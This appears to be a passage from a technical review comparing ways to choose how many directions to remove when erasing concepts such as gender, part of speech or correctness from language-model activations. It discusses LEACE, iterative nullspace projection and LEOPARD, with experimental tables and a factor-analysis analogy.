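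| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | Spectral removal | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing a random subspace of the same rank did almost nothing, so rank alone doesn't explain the damage. The paper plausibly concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech. But spectral removal did far more harm than LEACE at the same rank, even though the two methods delete the same subspace at the first layer, so much of the damage must depend on where an edit puts the activations. With LEACE, both Pythia models in the table still predicted text worse than the frequency baseline, so even an edit of minimum rank can be very destructive.

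### One learned direction against 32 rounds

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLACE, which finds the directions to remove by optimisation. It sets up a game between a linear predictor, which minimises its loss on the concept, and a projection that removes k directions, which maximises that loss. The user sets k in advance, and the paper recommends the smallest k that maximises the loss. The game has no known closed-form solution for classification, so RLACE updates the predictor and the projection in turn, searching over weighted averages of projections because they are easier to optimise.

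For linear regression on a single numerical label, Ravfogel and colleagues solve the game exactly. Deleting the direction of covariance between the activations and the label is enough to raise the predictor's error to the label's variance. They also prove that iterative nullspace projection doesn't generally find the smallest set of directions, because it deletes the direction of the regression weights instead.

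In the four-point LEACE example, the iterative method removes more than it needs to. The best regression computes x₂ − x₁, which equals z, so the method first deletes the direction (−1, 1). The average of the two coordinates, x₁ + z/2, remains and still covaries with the label, so the second round deletes that too and leaves nothing. Deleting x₂ at the start would have removed the label and preserved x₁.

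In *The Confidence Manifold* (February 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues applied both methods to the signal that separates correct from incorrect answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and ran the erasure test on five language models. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.50 for guessing.

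| Model | Before the edit | After RLACE, one direction | After 32 iterative rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

How strongly this result supports the smallest edit depends on whether the last two columns both come from refitted probes. The iterative column does, but Cho and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a new probe after the RLACE edit. If they did, removing one well-chosen direction erased information that removing 32 poorly chosen ones had left behind. If they reused the old probe, the result shows only that the old probe depended on the deleted direction, and the last two columns aren't comparable. The theory predicts the first outcome, but this experiment doesn't clearly confirm it.

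Other results from the study support the idea that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means. Classifying answers by their distance from the two class means in an eight-dimensional subspace came within 0.02 AUC of a trained linear probe across nine models. Using two or three centres per class made the results worse on Qwen2-7B.

The same study found that probes read correctness best from subspaces of two to eight dimensions. For GPT-2, the AUC was 0.718 with one dimension, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. These results are compatible with a guarding rank of one, because reading a concept can take more dimensions than erasing it. In the four-point example, a probe needs both coordinates to read the label exactly, but deleting one coordinate erases the label. Cho and colleagues warn that successful rank-one erasure doesn't show that the signal is one-dimensional.

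### What the guarantee leaves out

The main objection is that the guarantee covers only linear probes and the distribution of activations used to fit the edit. In the correlated tense example, the rank-two edit gives all three tenses the same mean, but the six combinations of tense and number still have six different values, so a nonlinear classifier could recover tense perfectly.

After mean projection on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network could still predict gender with 81.6% accuracy. This is a serious weakness because a language model's later layers are also nonlinear. But it isn't a good argument for removing more linear directions, since the same kind of network predicted gender slightly more accurately after 35 rounds of iterative removal. Guarding against nonlinear probes requires a different standard and usually a different kind of edit.

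The guarantee doesn't cover every linear classifier if the test is accuracy. Suppose 90% of class A have the value −1 and 10% have the value 9, while all of class B have the value 0. Both means are zero, so no linear predictor does better than a constant under a convex loss. But if the classes are equally common, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly. Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so an edit can meet LEACE's standard and still fail the accuracy standard used in *Null It Out*. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognise this weakness of means and propose a version based on a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

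Even within a single network, an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so edits fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when applied together. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the edits in layer order, each on the output of the layers already edited. An edit also makes the class means exactly equal only in the sample used to fit it.

Changing the dataset can do more damage. Cho and colleagues found that the direction for correctness on TruthfulQA had a cosine of only 0.08 with the direction on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers. Removing the TruthfulQA direction would leave the HaluEval direction with 99.7% of its length.

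Pooling the datasets doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose two datasets are the same size, with both classes equally common in each, and the class means differ by (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. The pooled difference is (0.5, 0.5). Removing that direction leaves differences of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which cancel in the pooled data but can still be detected in each dataset separately. An editor has to remove two dimensions to eliminate the difference in both. With m datasets and K classes, the minimum can be as high as m(K − 1), provided the layer is wide enough. The theory still gives an exact number, but only once the editor has decided which distributions the edit has to cover.

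Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, object that removing even the fewest directions needed for exact erasure can be too much. To find out what a medical model uses beyond the features that experts consider, they remove the overlap with those features and examine the rest. In their toy example, a four-dimensional activation corresponds to four expert measurements, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. All four are above zero, so the cross-covariance matrix has rank four and exact erasure deletes the entire activation. Their method removes only the two directions with the strongest correlations. This preserves the other two signals, which may be useful for prediction, but leaves some of the expert information readable.

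## The case for removing directions until no probe can read the concept

Other researchers worry that an edit of minimum rank removes too little. They think networks store most concepts redundantly in many directions, so an editor can't know in advance how many to delete. They recommend deleting directions until a newly trained probe can no longer read the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced the best-known method of this kind, concluded that gender in one set of word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

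The simplest redundant activation has two coordinates, h = (y, y), where y is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe can still read the concept perfectly from the second. With a hundred copies, removing the concept one coordinate at a time would take a hundred rounds.

Psychologists build this kind of redundancy into questionnaires on purpose. If several items measure academic achievement, dropping one barely affects how well the rest measure it. But a factor analyst would still count one factor, however many items load on it. The main question for concept erasure is whether redundancy should increase the number of dimensions removed, even when it doesn't increase the number of factors.

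### Early attempts to remove gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News articles. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because some words have other meanings (as in "to grandfather a regulation") and partly because of chance.

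A principal component analysis showed that one direction explained most of the variance in the ten differences. For ten random vectors, the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore treated gender as a single direction, although their algorithm accepts any number k and they acknowledged that the gender subspace might be larger. Schmidt had independently proposed removing several dimensions, one for each gender pair.

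Bolukbasi et al. (2016) set the component of every gender-neutral word along the gender direction to zero and made these words equally distant from both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". They recognised that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other. "Receptionist", for example, was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

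Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of the bias remained after the edit. They selected the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words, ranked by their original position along the he–she direction, and excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". A clustering algorithm sorted the words into the two groups with 99.9% accuracy using the original vectors and 92.5% using the edited ones. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.25% on the original vectors and 88.88% on the edited ones.

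The edit failed because most pairs of words stayed about as similar as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A second method did no better. It trained new vectors that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could drop, but the classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy.

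These results are strong evidence that the edits were incomplete, but weaker evidence that they needed to remove more dimensions. The classifier was nonlinear, so it may have used information that no linear edit is meant to remove. Both methods also relied on a few hand-picked word pairs to define gender. A better direction might have removed more of the gender information, as mean projection later did on another set of vectors.

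### How iterative nullspace projection works

Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked direction with a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Its weights form a matrix W, which has a single row if there are two classes.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which W gives a score of zero. This deletes every direction the classifier used.
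3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class, or until a preset number of rounds is over.

With two classes, each round deletes one direction, so n rounds give an edit of rank n. Each new classifier is trained on activations with no component along the earlier directions, so its direction is orthogonal to them. The rounds therefore combine into one orthogonal projection.

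Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from each round. The distance between two activations shrinks by at most the difference between their components along the deleted direction, so two equally masculine words stay as far apart as before. But this limit applies to each round separately, and small losses can add up over hundreds of rounds.

Their first experiment used GloVe vectors for 7,500 masculine, 7,500 feminine and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds of removing directions, when a linear classifier could only guess at a word's gender, they repeated several of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The overlap between automatically formed clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, and male and female names no longer differed significantly in their associations with career and family words. The words nearest each profession changed much less, with the correlation between a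 profession's original gender bias and the bias of its neighbours falling from 0.852 to 0.734.

Among nonlinear classifiers, a small neural network could still predict gender, but the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. Whether an edit counts as finished therefore depends on the kind of probe.

The best evidence for learning the directions from data came from a comparison with hand-picked ones. After ten rounds of the loop, a linear classifier predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy. Deleting the differences between the words in ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man", only reduced accuracy to 80.7%. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because a classifier with three classes can delete up to three directions per round. But it suggests that people picking directions by hand miss many of the ways in which word vectors encode gender. It also shows that the choice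 of directions matters a lot even when the number is similar, which supporters of the smallest edit would also accept.

Agreement with human judgements of word similarity also improved on three tests besides the one described in the previous section. On MTurk-771, the correlation rose from 0.684 to 0.728. Ravfogel and colleagues found the improvement surprising and suggested that gender had been distorting the similarities. But removing random directions later produced most of the gain on the first test, which makes that explanation less likely.

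### The cost of many rounds

When Ravfogel and colleagues moved from word vectors to BERT, the loop required more computation. They used 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions and trained 300 classifiers to remove gender. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier was right fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The later LEACE experiment on biographies reduced a similar gap by slightly more after removing a single direction, and accuracy fell by only 2.0 points. The experiments differ in some details (Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession, to catch gender information within professions), but the other 299 classifiers had no clear benefit.

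The loop reduced accuracy more when the concept was correlated with the task. In an experiment on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about whether the writer used African American English and then predicted whether the tweet was happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common among happy tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. They call the number of rounds in this experiment "somehow arbitrary", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of stopping when a probe fails.

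Elazar and colleagues applied that rule more strictly when they removed grammatical properties from BERT, continuing until the last classifier scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. The table compares the number of directions they removed with K − 1, which is always enough for linear guardedness.

| Property | Classes (K) | K − 1 | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
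| End of a phrase | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Named entities | 19 | 18 | 133 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 11 | 264 |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 44 | 585 |
| Grammatical dependency | 41 | 40 | 738 |

On another set of activations, from words masked in BERT's input, the loop produced 820 directions for grammatical dependency. The layer has only 768 dimensions, so the directions can't all have been independent. Removing them left BERT with no useful information for predicting words.

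Elazar and colleagues also tested whether their edits had removed anything besides the intended property. They supplied the correct label as an extra input and retrained the later part of the model. If the edit had removed only the property, this should have restored BERT's original word-prediction accuracy of about 94%. For five of the six properties in the table, accuracy after retraining was between 92.7% and 97.3%. For grammatical dependency it was only 73.8%, so the 738 deleted directions must have contained other information that BERT needed.

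### How much a refitted probe recovers

The most direct case for refitting comes from a set of experiments published in June 2026. In causal probing, researchers often delete only the direction a probe has found, and if performance hardly changes, they conclude that the network didn't need the information. This conclusion is unsafe if other directions still carry the information.

The experimenters trained small networks on three tasks:

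- **Parity:** deciding whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones so far (two possible answers).
- **Permutations:** tracking the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects (six answers).
- **Brackets:** tracking how many brackets are open at each point in a string (eleven answers, from 0 to 10).

They used five designs, each with four layers of width 128, and trained each one four times per task. One was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Two were versions of Mamba, which processes a sequence by updating a running summary. The other two were older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU.

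Deleting one probe direction didn't remove the answer. A refitted probe regained its original accuracy in every tested combination of task and network, even after every direction the first probe had used was deleted. On parity and permutations, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance. Someone who hadn't refitted the probe might have concluded that the networks didn't use the information.

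The experimenters then ran iterative nullspace projection at the first layer where a probe could read the answer well, removing at most 100 directions. The table shows averages for three of the five designs. The last two columns give the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost, so 100% means its accuracy fell to chance.

| Task (chance) | Network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss from a random subspace of the same rank |
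|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (50%) | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations (17%) | Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| | Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| | LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Brackets (9%) | Transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| | Mamba | 100 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 30.7% |
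| | LSTM | 100 | 42.2% | 85.7% | 63.1% |

For parity and permutations, this reverses the earlier conclusion. The networks depended heavily on the deleted subspaces, and the random-subspace control shows that the number of dimensions deleted cannot alone explain the damage. The bracket results are harder to interpret because deleting any 100 of 128 dimensions is destructive. The contrast is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with the probe directions deleted and 4% with random ones, while the LSTM lost 57% and 28%.

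Most of these edits were unfinished by the view's own standard. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and design, at least some runs reached the deletion limit before a refitted probe fell to chance. The experimenters also fine-tuned two pretrained models with layers of width 768, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, on parity and brackets. They allowed up to 256 deletions, but the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, Pythia lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were removed. On brackets, Pythia lost 92%, but it also lost 42% when a random subspace of the same size was removed. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

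Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a network can still do its task. The LSTM lost nearly all its ability to track parity even though a refitted probe could still read the answer with 85.9% accuracy. In one run of the small Mamba network, 23 deletions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task as well as before, presumably because the answer survived in a nonlinear form.

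### Redundant concepts or badly chosen directions

An editor doesn't need to remove many directions just because the concept is stored redundantly. In the example h = (y, y), removing the single direction (1, 1)/√2 removes both copies of y. As in the earlier four-point example, the editor needs more rounds when removing the direction of the probe's weights instead of the direction in which the concept shifts the activations.

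Suppose the two copies are noisy, so that h = (y + e₁, y + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4. If the two classes are equally common, the best linear probe gives the first copy, which is less noisy, four times the weight of the second. But the concept shifts both coordinates equally, so the class means differ along (1, 1).

| Direction deleted | Best accuracy of a refitted linear probe |
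|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| (4, 1), the probe's weights | 65% |
| (1, 1), the difference between the class means | 50% |

If an editor deletes the probe's direction, they need a second round, and that round removes everything that remains. Deleting the direction (1, 1) instead removes the concept in one step and preserves the difference between the two noise terms, which could carry other information.

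If two classes have the same covariance matrix S and their means differ by δ, the best linear probe points along S⁻¹δ. Deleting that direction leaves part of δ in place unless S⁻¹δ is parallel to δ. The two are parallel if the activations vary equally in all directions, but real activations usually don't. A refitted probe should therefore often succeed after one deletion even when the guarding rank is one. Parity has only two classes, so its guarding rank for affine edits is one. The loop deleted 66 to 100 directions on average in the small networks, far more than this minimum.

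Factor analysts make the same distinction between loadings and scoring weights. Scoring weights determine how much each item counts when estimating a person's standing on a factor. In the noisy example, both items have the same loading, but the less noisy one gets four times the weight. An editor should delete the direction given by the loadings, but iterative nullspace projection deletes a direction close to the one given by the scoring weights.

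A large stopping count is therefore weak evidence of redundancy. Jin and colleagues prove that an invertible change of coordinates, which preserves all the information in the activations, can raise the count from one to two while the guarding rank stays at one.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared iterative nullspace projection with mean projection on BERT. Iterative nullspace projection removed 779 directions for grammatical dependency, 765 for fine-grained part of speech and 240 for coarse-grained part of speech. Mean projection removed 41, 45 and 12, respectively. Before the edits, BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

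| | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | 11.4 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Refitted probe, iterative | 9.7 | 10.8 | 33.9 |
| Refitted probe, mean projection | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| Word prediction, iterative | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Word prediction, random subspace of the same rank as iterative | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Word prediction, mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |

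For the first two properties, the iterative edit did less damage than deleting the same number of random directions, so we can't tell from its effect on word prediction whether BERT uses the property. Mean projection left slightly more of these two properties readable, about three percentage points above guessing, which supporters of exhaustive removal can fairly call incomplete. But deleting more than 700 further directions to remove that remainder also destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words, which seems a very bad trade.

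Some concepts don't appear to be redundant. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how three small language models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. They probed token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for words and word fragments before its first layer. A linear probe distinguished vowel sounds from consonant sounds with over 99.8% accuracy, and it correctly classified nearly all the words with misleading spellings, such as "hour" and "university".

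After Kim and Lee deleted that one direction, a second linear probe did no better than chance in cross-validation, and a nonlinear probe stayed near chance. On the misleading spellings, the second linear probe scored between 42% and 73%, but each model had at most 50 of these words. A simple distinction between sounds may be unusually likely to lie along a single direction in vectors the model hasn't yet processed. Still, the result shows that an editor shouldn't assume a concept is stored redundantly without testing for it.

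A refitted probe may succeed for reasons other than redundancy. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect whether the model had been told to show a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, or its opposite. Probe accuracy averaged 89.3% across seven traits before any edit. It fell to 66.3% after LEACE removed one direction and to 66.9% after iterative nullspace projection removed twenty. Removing twenty random directions left it at 89.1%.

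Neither method came close to chance (50%), and the nineteen extra directions didn't help. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each edit to only 120 examples, far fewer than the activations have dimensions, so the estimated directions were probably inaccurate. If so, collecting more examples would help more than running more rounds. An editor can check this by refitting the probe on the examples used to fit the edit and on new ones. If a LEACE edit has equalised the class means in the examples used to fit it, but a probe trained and tested on new examples still succeeds, the edit hasn't generalised, and that alone is no reason to raise its rank.

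## The case for setting the rank by the purpose of the edit

Other researchers think an editor should first state the purpose of the edit and then choose the rank that serves it best, so the best rank for the same concept in the same network can vary. They reject the assumption, shared by both views so far, that a concept has one right rank that a theorem or a series of probes can find. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which introduces the erasure method LEOPARD, states that there is "no universally optimal rank".

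On this view, each of the earlier positions suits a particular goal. Preventing any linear probe from beating a constant guess requires removing as many dimensions as the rank of the cross-covariance matrix. Making a small neural network fail as well usually requires removing far more.

### Why there may be no true number of factors

Preacher and colleagues describe why some psychologists similarly doubt that a true number of factors exists or matters. Cattell argued that if the common factor model were correct, there would be many more factors than measured variables, and Humphreys thought the number was probably infinite. Others accept that the number may be finite but doubt that anyone could find it from a real sample. Still others consider the question unimportant because they want models that describe and predict well.

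Preacher and colleagues therefore ask which number is best for a stated goal, and they split a model's total error into two parts:

overall discrepancy ≈ approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the gap that would remain if the analyst fitted the model to the entire population. Estimation error comes from having only a sample. Adding factors reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, because the analyst has to estimate more loadings from the same data.

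Suppose that two, three and four factors leave approximation errors of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05, and that each factor adds an estimation error of 5/N in a sample of N people. With 100 people, the totals are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.25, so two factors are best. With 1,000 people, the totals are 0.110, 0.075 and 0.070, so four factors are best, even though the population is the same.

An analyst who wants to get closest to the truth should minimise approximation error without adding factors that barely improve the fit, while one who wants the most replicable model, meaning the one that best predicts new samples, should minimise total error.

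### Which fit index serves which goal

Preacher and colleagues tested four indices. The first, RMSEA, estimates how badly a model would fit the population, per degree of freedom, and they chose the smallest number of factors that brought it below 0.05. The second is more lenient and applies the same limit to the lower end of RMSEA's 90% confidence interval. The other two, AIC and BIC, add a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. The penalty per parameter is 2 points in AIC and the natural logarithm of the sample size in BIC.

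The simulated tests had 9, 12 or 15 variables and one to five major factors, which explained 60% of the variance. They also included minor factors, so no model fitted perfectly. For the first goal, the target was the number of major factors. The lower bound of RMSEA rarely gave too many factors at any sample size from 100 to 3,000. AIC did well with 100 people but gave far too many factors in larger samples.

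For the second goal, they fitted each model to one sample and measured how well it predicted another from the same population. With 100 people, the most replicable number of factors was usually the number of major factors, and all four indices gave that number. The most replicable number rose with sample size, sometimes substantially, because the analyst could estimate minor influences accurately in larger samples. AIC followed this rise best, so the tendency that made it unreliable for the first goal was useful here.

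The two goals also led to different answers on the Personal Values Questionnaire. BIC selected three factors, the lower bound of RMSEA four, RMSEA itself five and AIC eight. (Preacher and colleagues describe the lower bound as favouring three, but it was 0.051 with three factors and 0.044 with four, so their rule selects four.) The penalties explain much of the disagreement. Adding a fourth factor added 27 parameters and reduced the misfit by about 96 points. That reduction is larger than AIC's penalty of 54 points for those parameters but smaller than BIC's penalty of about 145, so only AIC favours adding the factor.

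Preacher and colleagues then used the other 213 students with complete answers to test the predictions. Seven factors predicted this second group best. The researchers consider AIC's choice of eight very close, but eight factors predicted the group slightly worse than four did. Most of the improvement had also come by the third factor, with the log-likelihood rising by 162 points between two and three factors and by only 21 between three and seven. When the goals conflict, Preacher and colleagues recommend the more replicable model, if it fits acceptably and its factors are still interpretable.

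Part of this reasoning carries over to editing a network. Removing too few directions leaves some of the concept in place no matter how much data the editor has, which resembles approximation error. Estimating more directions from the same examples also adds noise. But collateral damage has no counterpart in the formula, because deleting an extra direction does harm even with unlimited data.

The two errors in factor analysis are also on the same scale, so an analyst can add them and minimize the total. A concept that is still readable after the edit and an ability that the edit damaged have no natural common scale. An editor has to decide how much damage is acceptable for a given amount of removal, and that decision depends on the purpose of the edit.

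### Matching whole distributions

LEACE makes the class means equal, which is enough to defeat linear probes. LEOPARD aims to make the entire distributions equal, so that nonlinear probes have nothing to use either. It measures the difference between two classes with the maximum mean discrepancy, which starts from a similarity score for pairs of activations:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity score is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within class A, plus the average within class B, minus twice the average between the classes. With this score, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

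In an earlier example, 90% of class A had the value −1, 10% had the value 9, and all of class B had the value 0. The class means were equal, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.82 within class A, 1 within class B and 0.546 between them. The squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 1 − 2 × 0.546 = 0.73, so LEOPARD would detect the difference.

LEOPARD searches for a matrix V whose r columns span the subspace to keep, and the edit is x′ = VVᵀx. (The figures below count the dimensions removed, d − r.) The user sets r, and the method adjusts V by gradient descent to minimise

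γ‖VᵀV − I‖² + the squared discrepancies between all pairs of classes.

The first term, weighted by γ, pushes the columns of V towards having length one and being at right angles to each other. After training, the method replaces VVᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

LEOPARD works better in a cascaded version that first deletes K − 1 dimensions with an orthogonal form of LEACE, then searches the rest. On GloVe word vectors with 175 of 300 dimensions removed, a small neural network trained on the edited vectors distinguished masculine from feminine words with 51.8% accuracy after the cascaded version and 65.6% after the standard one. The developers think the standard version has difficulty removing strong linear signals.

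Matching distributions can require removing many more dimensions than matching means. Suppose ten coordinates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. The means are equal, so the guarding rank for linear probes is zero. But the classes differ in spread along every direction, so a projection has to remove all ten dimensions to make their distributions match. A nonlinear edit could instead divide the ten coordinates by their combined length, which would make the distributions identical while preserving the direction of each activation.

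### What different ranks remove

The table shows results for the cascaded version on BERT activations from short biographies. The middle column gives the accuracy of a refitted nonlinear probe for gender, where guessing would score 53.5%. The last column gives the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier trained to predict profession from the edited activations.

| Dimensions removed (of 768) | Gender probe | Profession classifier |
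|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 1 (LEACE only) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 268 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 418 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 518 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 618 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 718 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

An edit of minimum rank does almost nothing here to stop a nonlinear probe from recovering gender. Bringing the probe close to chance requires removing over 600 dimensions, which lowers accuracy on professions by about 14 percentage points. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated.

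Rank alone is a poor guide to the trade-off between removing gender information and preserving profession accuracy. The standard version removed 618 dimensions, which left gender accuracy at 82.1% and profession accuracy at 75.5%. The cascaded version removed only 268 dimensions, yet it removed gender information slightly better and had the same profession accuracy.

Projection is also not always the best kind of edit. The LEOPARD paper compares its method with FaRM, which edits activations with a neural network. On the biographies, FaRM reduced the gender probe's accuracy to 58.8% and the profession classifier's to 55.6%, a clearly worse result than LEOPARD's with 618 dimensions removed. On tweets labelled by dialect, FaRM did better than LEOPARD on both measures. It reduced the dialect probe's accuracy to 53.7% and left sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, compared with 57.2% and 70.2% for LEOPARD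 after deleting 285 of 300 dimensions. A poor trade-off at every rank may therefore be a reason to change the method.

### Thresholds and plateaus

The LEOPARD paper suggests two ways to choose the rank. The first is to set a threshold on a measure of erasure and remove the fewest dimensions that meet it. Among the ranks in the table, a limit of 60% on the gender probe would mean removing 518 dimensions, and a limit of 56% would mean 618.

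A fairness goal could lead to a different rank, but "fairness" is too vague to determine which one. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession was 0.156 before the edit, 0.104 with 418 dimensions removed and 0.106 with 518. If the goal were to bring the gap below 0.11, removing the last 100 dimensions would have lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for no benefit. However, removing them also roughly halved the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women, from 0.27 to 0.13.

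The other approach is to plot erasure and usefulness at many ranks and look for a plateau. Between 618 and 718 dimensions, the gender probe lost 1.8 points while the profession classifier lost 11.4, so there is little reason to remove more than 618. Like the scree test in factor analysis, this approach relies on someone judging where a curve flattens, and it doesn't show whether the edit is good enough for its purpose.

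Both approaches depend on a sound measure. The LEOPARD paper plots description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with a probe's help. A higher figure should mean better erasure. On the word vectors, the cascaded version scored 34.1 kilobits with 225 dimensions removed and 25.9 with 275, although the probe was near chance both times. With a threshold of 30 kilobits, the first edit would pass and the second would fail. Transmitting the 10,777 training labels without a probe should take about 17 kilobits (1.58 bits for each three-way label), so higher scores probably reflect confident mistakes by the probe more than better erasure.

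### Deciding what to protect

Several methods published in 2026 account for an edit's purpose by specifying what the edit must preserve. Many were designed for image generators, where a developer might want to remove one artist's style without affecting others.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) edits the vectors that carry a prompt's content into the image. Its method, PARSE, first subtracts the part of the target concept's directions that lies in the subspace of the retained concepts, then projects out what is left. Suppose a retained concept points along (1, 0) and the target along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the overlap leaves (0, 0.8), so the edit removes the direction (0, 1). The retained concept is unchanged, but the target becomes (0.6, 0) and keeps 0.6 of its length. When the target overlaps with the retained concepts, the edit therefore can't remove it completely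 while leaving them unchanged.

PARSE then adapts the rank over up to five rounds. In each round, it searches for an input that makes the edited model produce the target again, and adds a direction only if more than 0.6 of that input's length lies outside both the retained and the already erased subspaces.

Saha and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately when removing nudity. Without the adaptive step, one strong attack recovered the concept in 24.0% of attempts, compared with 3.4% for the full method. Without the protection step, the attack succeeded in 4.2% of attempts, but image quality was worse, with an FID score (lower is better) of 15.20, compared with 14.24 for the full method and 14.23 for the unedited model. Changing the 0.6 threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 barely affected the results. These comparisons support searching for failures after an edit, but removing an entire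 step doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

Protecting concepts requires a second choice of rank, which is how many of their directions to protect. Saha and colleagues' retained sets averaged about 40,000 concepts, far more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. If the retained concepts spanned the entire space, subtracting them would leave nothing to erase. For large sets, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) protects only the strongest r directions, found by singular value decomposition. It also suggests protecting only related concepts, since erasing one concept mainly affects its neighbours. The main method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) avoids a sharp cutoff by giving less weight to directions that the retained concepts use heavily. This is less brittle, but it doesn't guarantee that retained concepts stay exactly the same.

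Protecting the concepts that should remain matters more when developers remove many related ones. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that erasing more and more celebrities damaged a model's ability to draw people in general. Their method adds a product AB to a weight matrix W, so that an input h produces Wh + ABh. They fix B so that Bh is close to zero for inputs about the broader category, such as "person", and train only A.

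The rank here is the size of the weight update, not the number of dimensions deleted from the activations, and Tu and colleagues set it to five. The design of the matrix B may matter less than they suggest. On a score for how well images of the broader categories matched their prompts, a standard version that trains both matrices got 25.19, a version with B fixed at random values got 26.08, and the full method got 26.21. Most of the improvement therefore came from restricting what the method could train.

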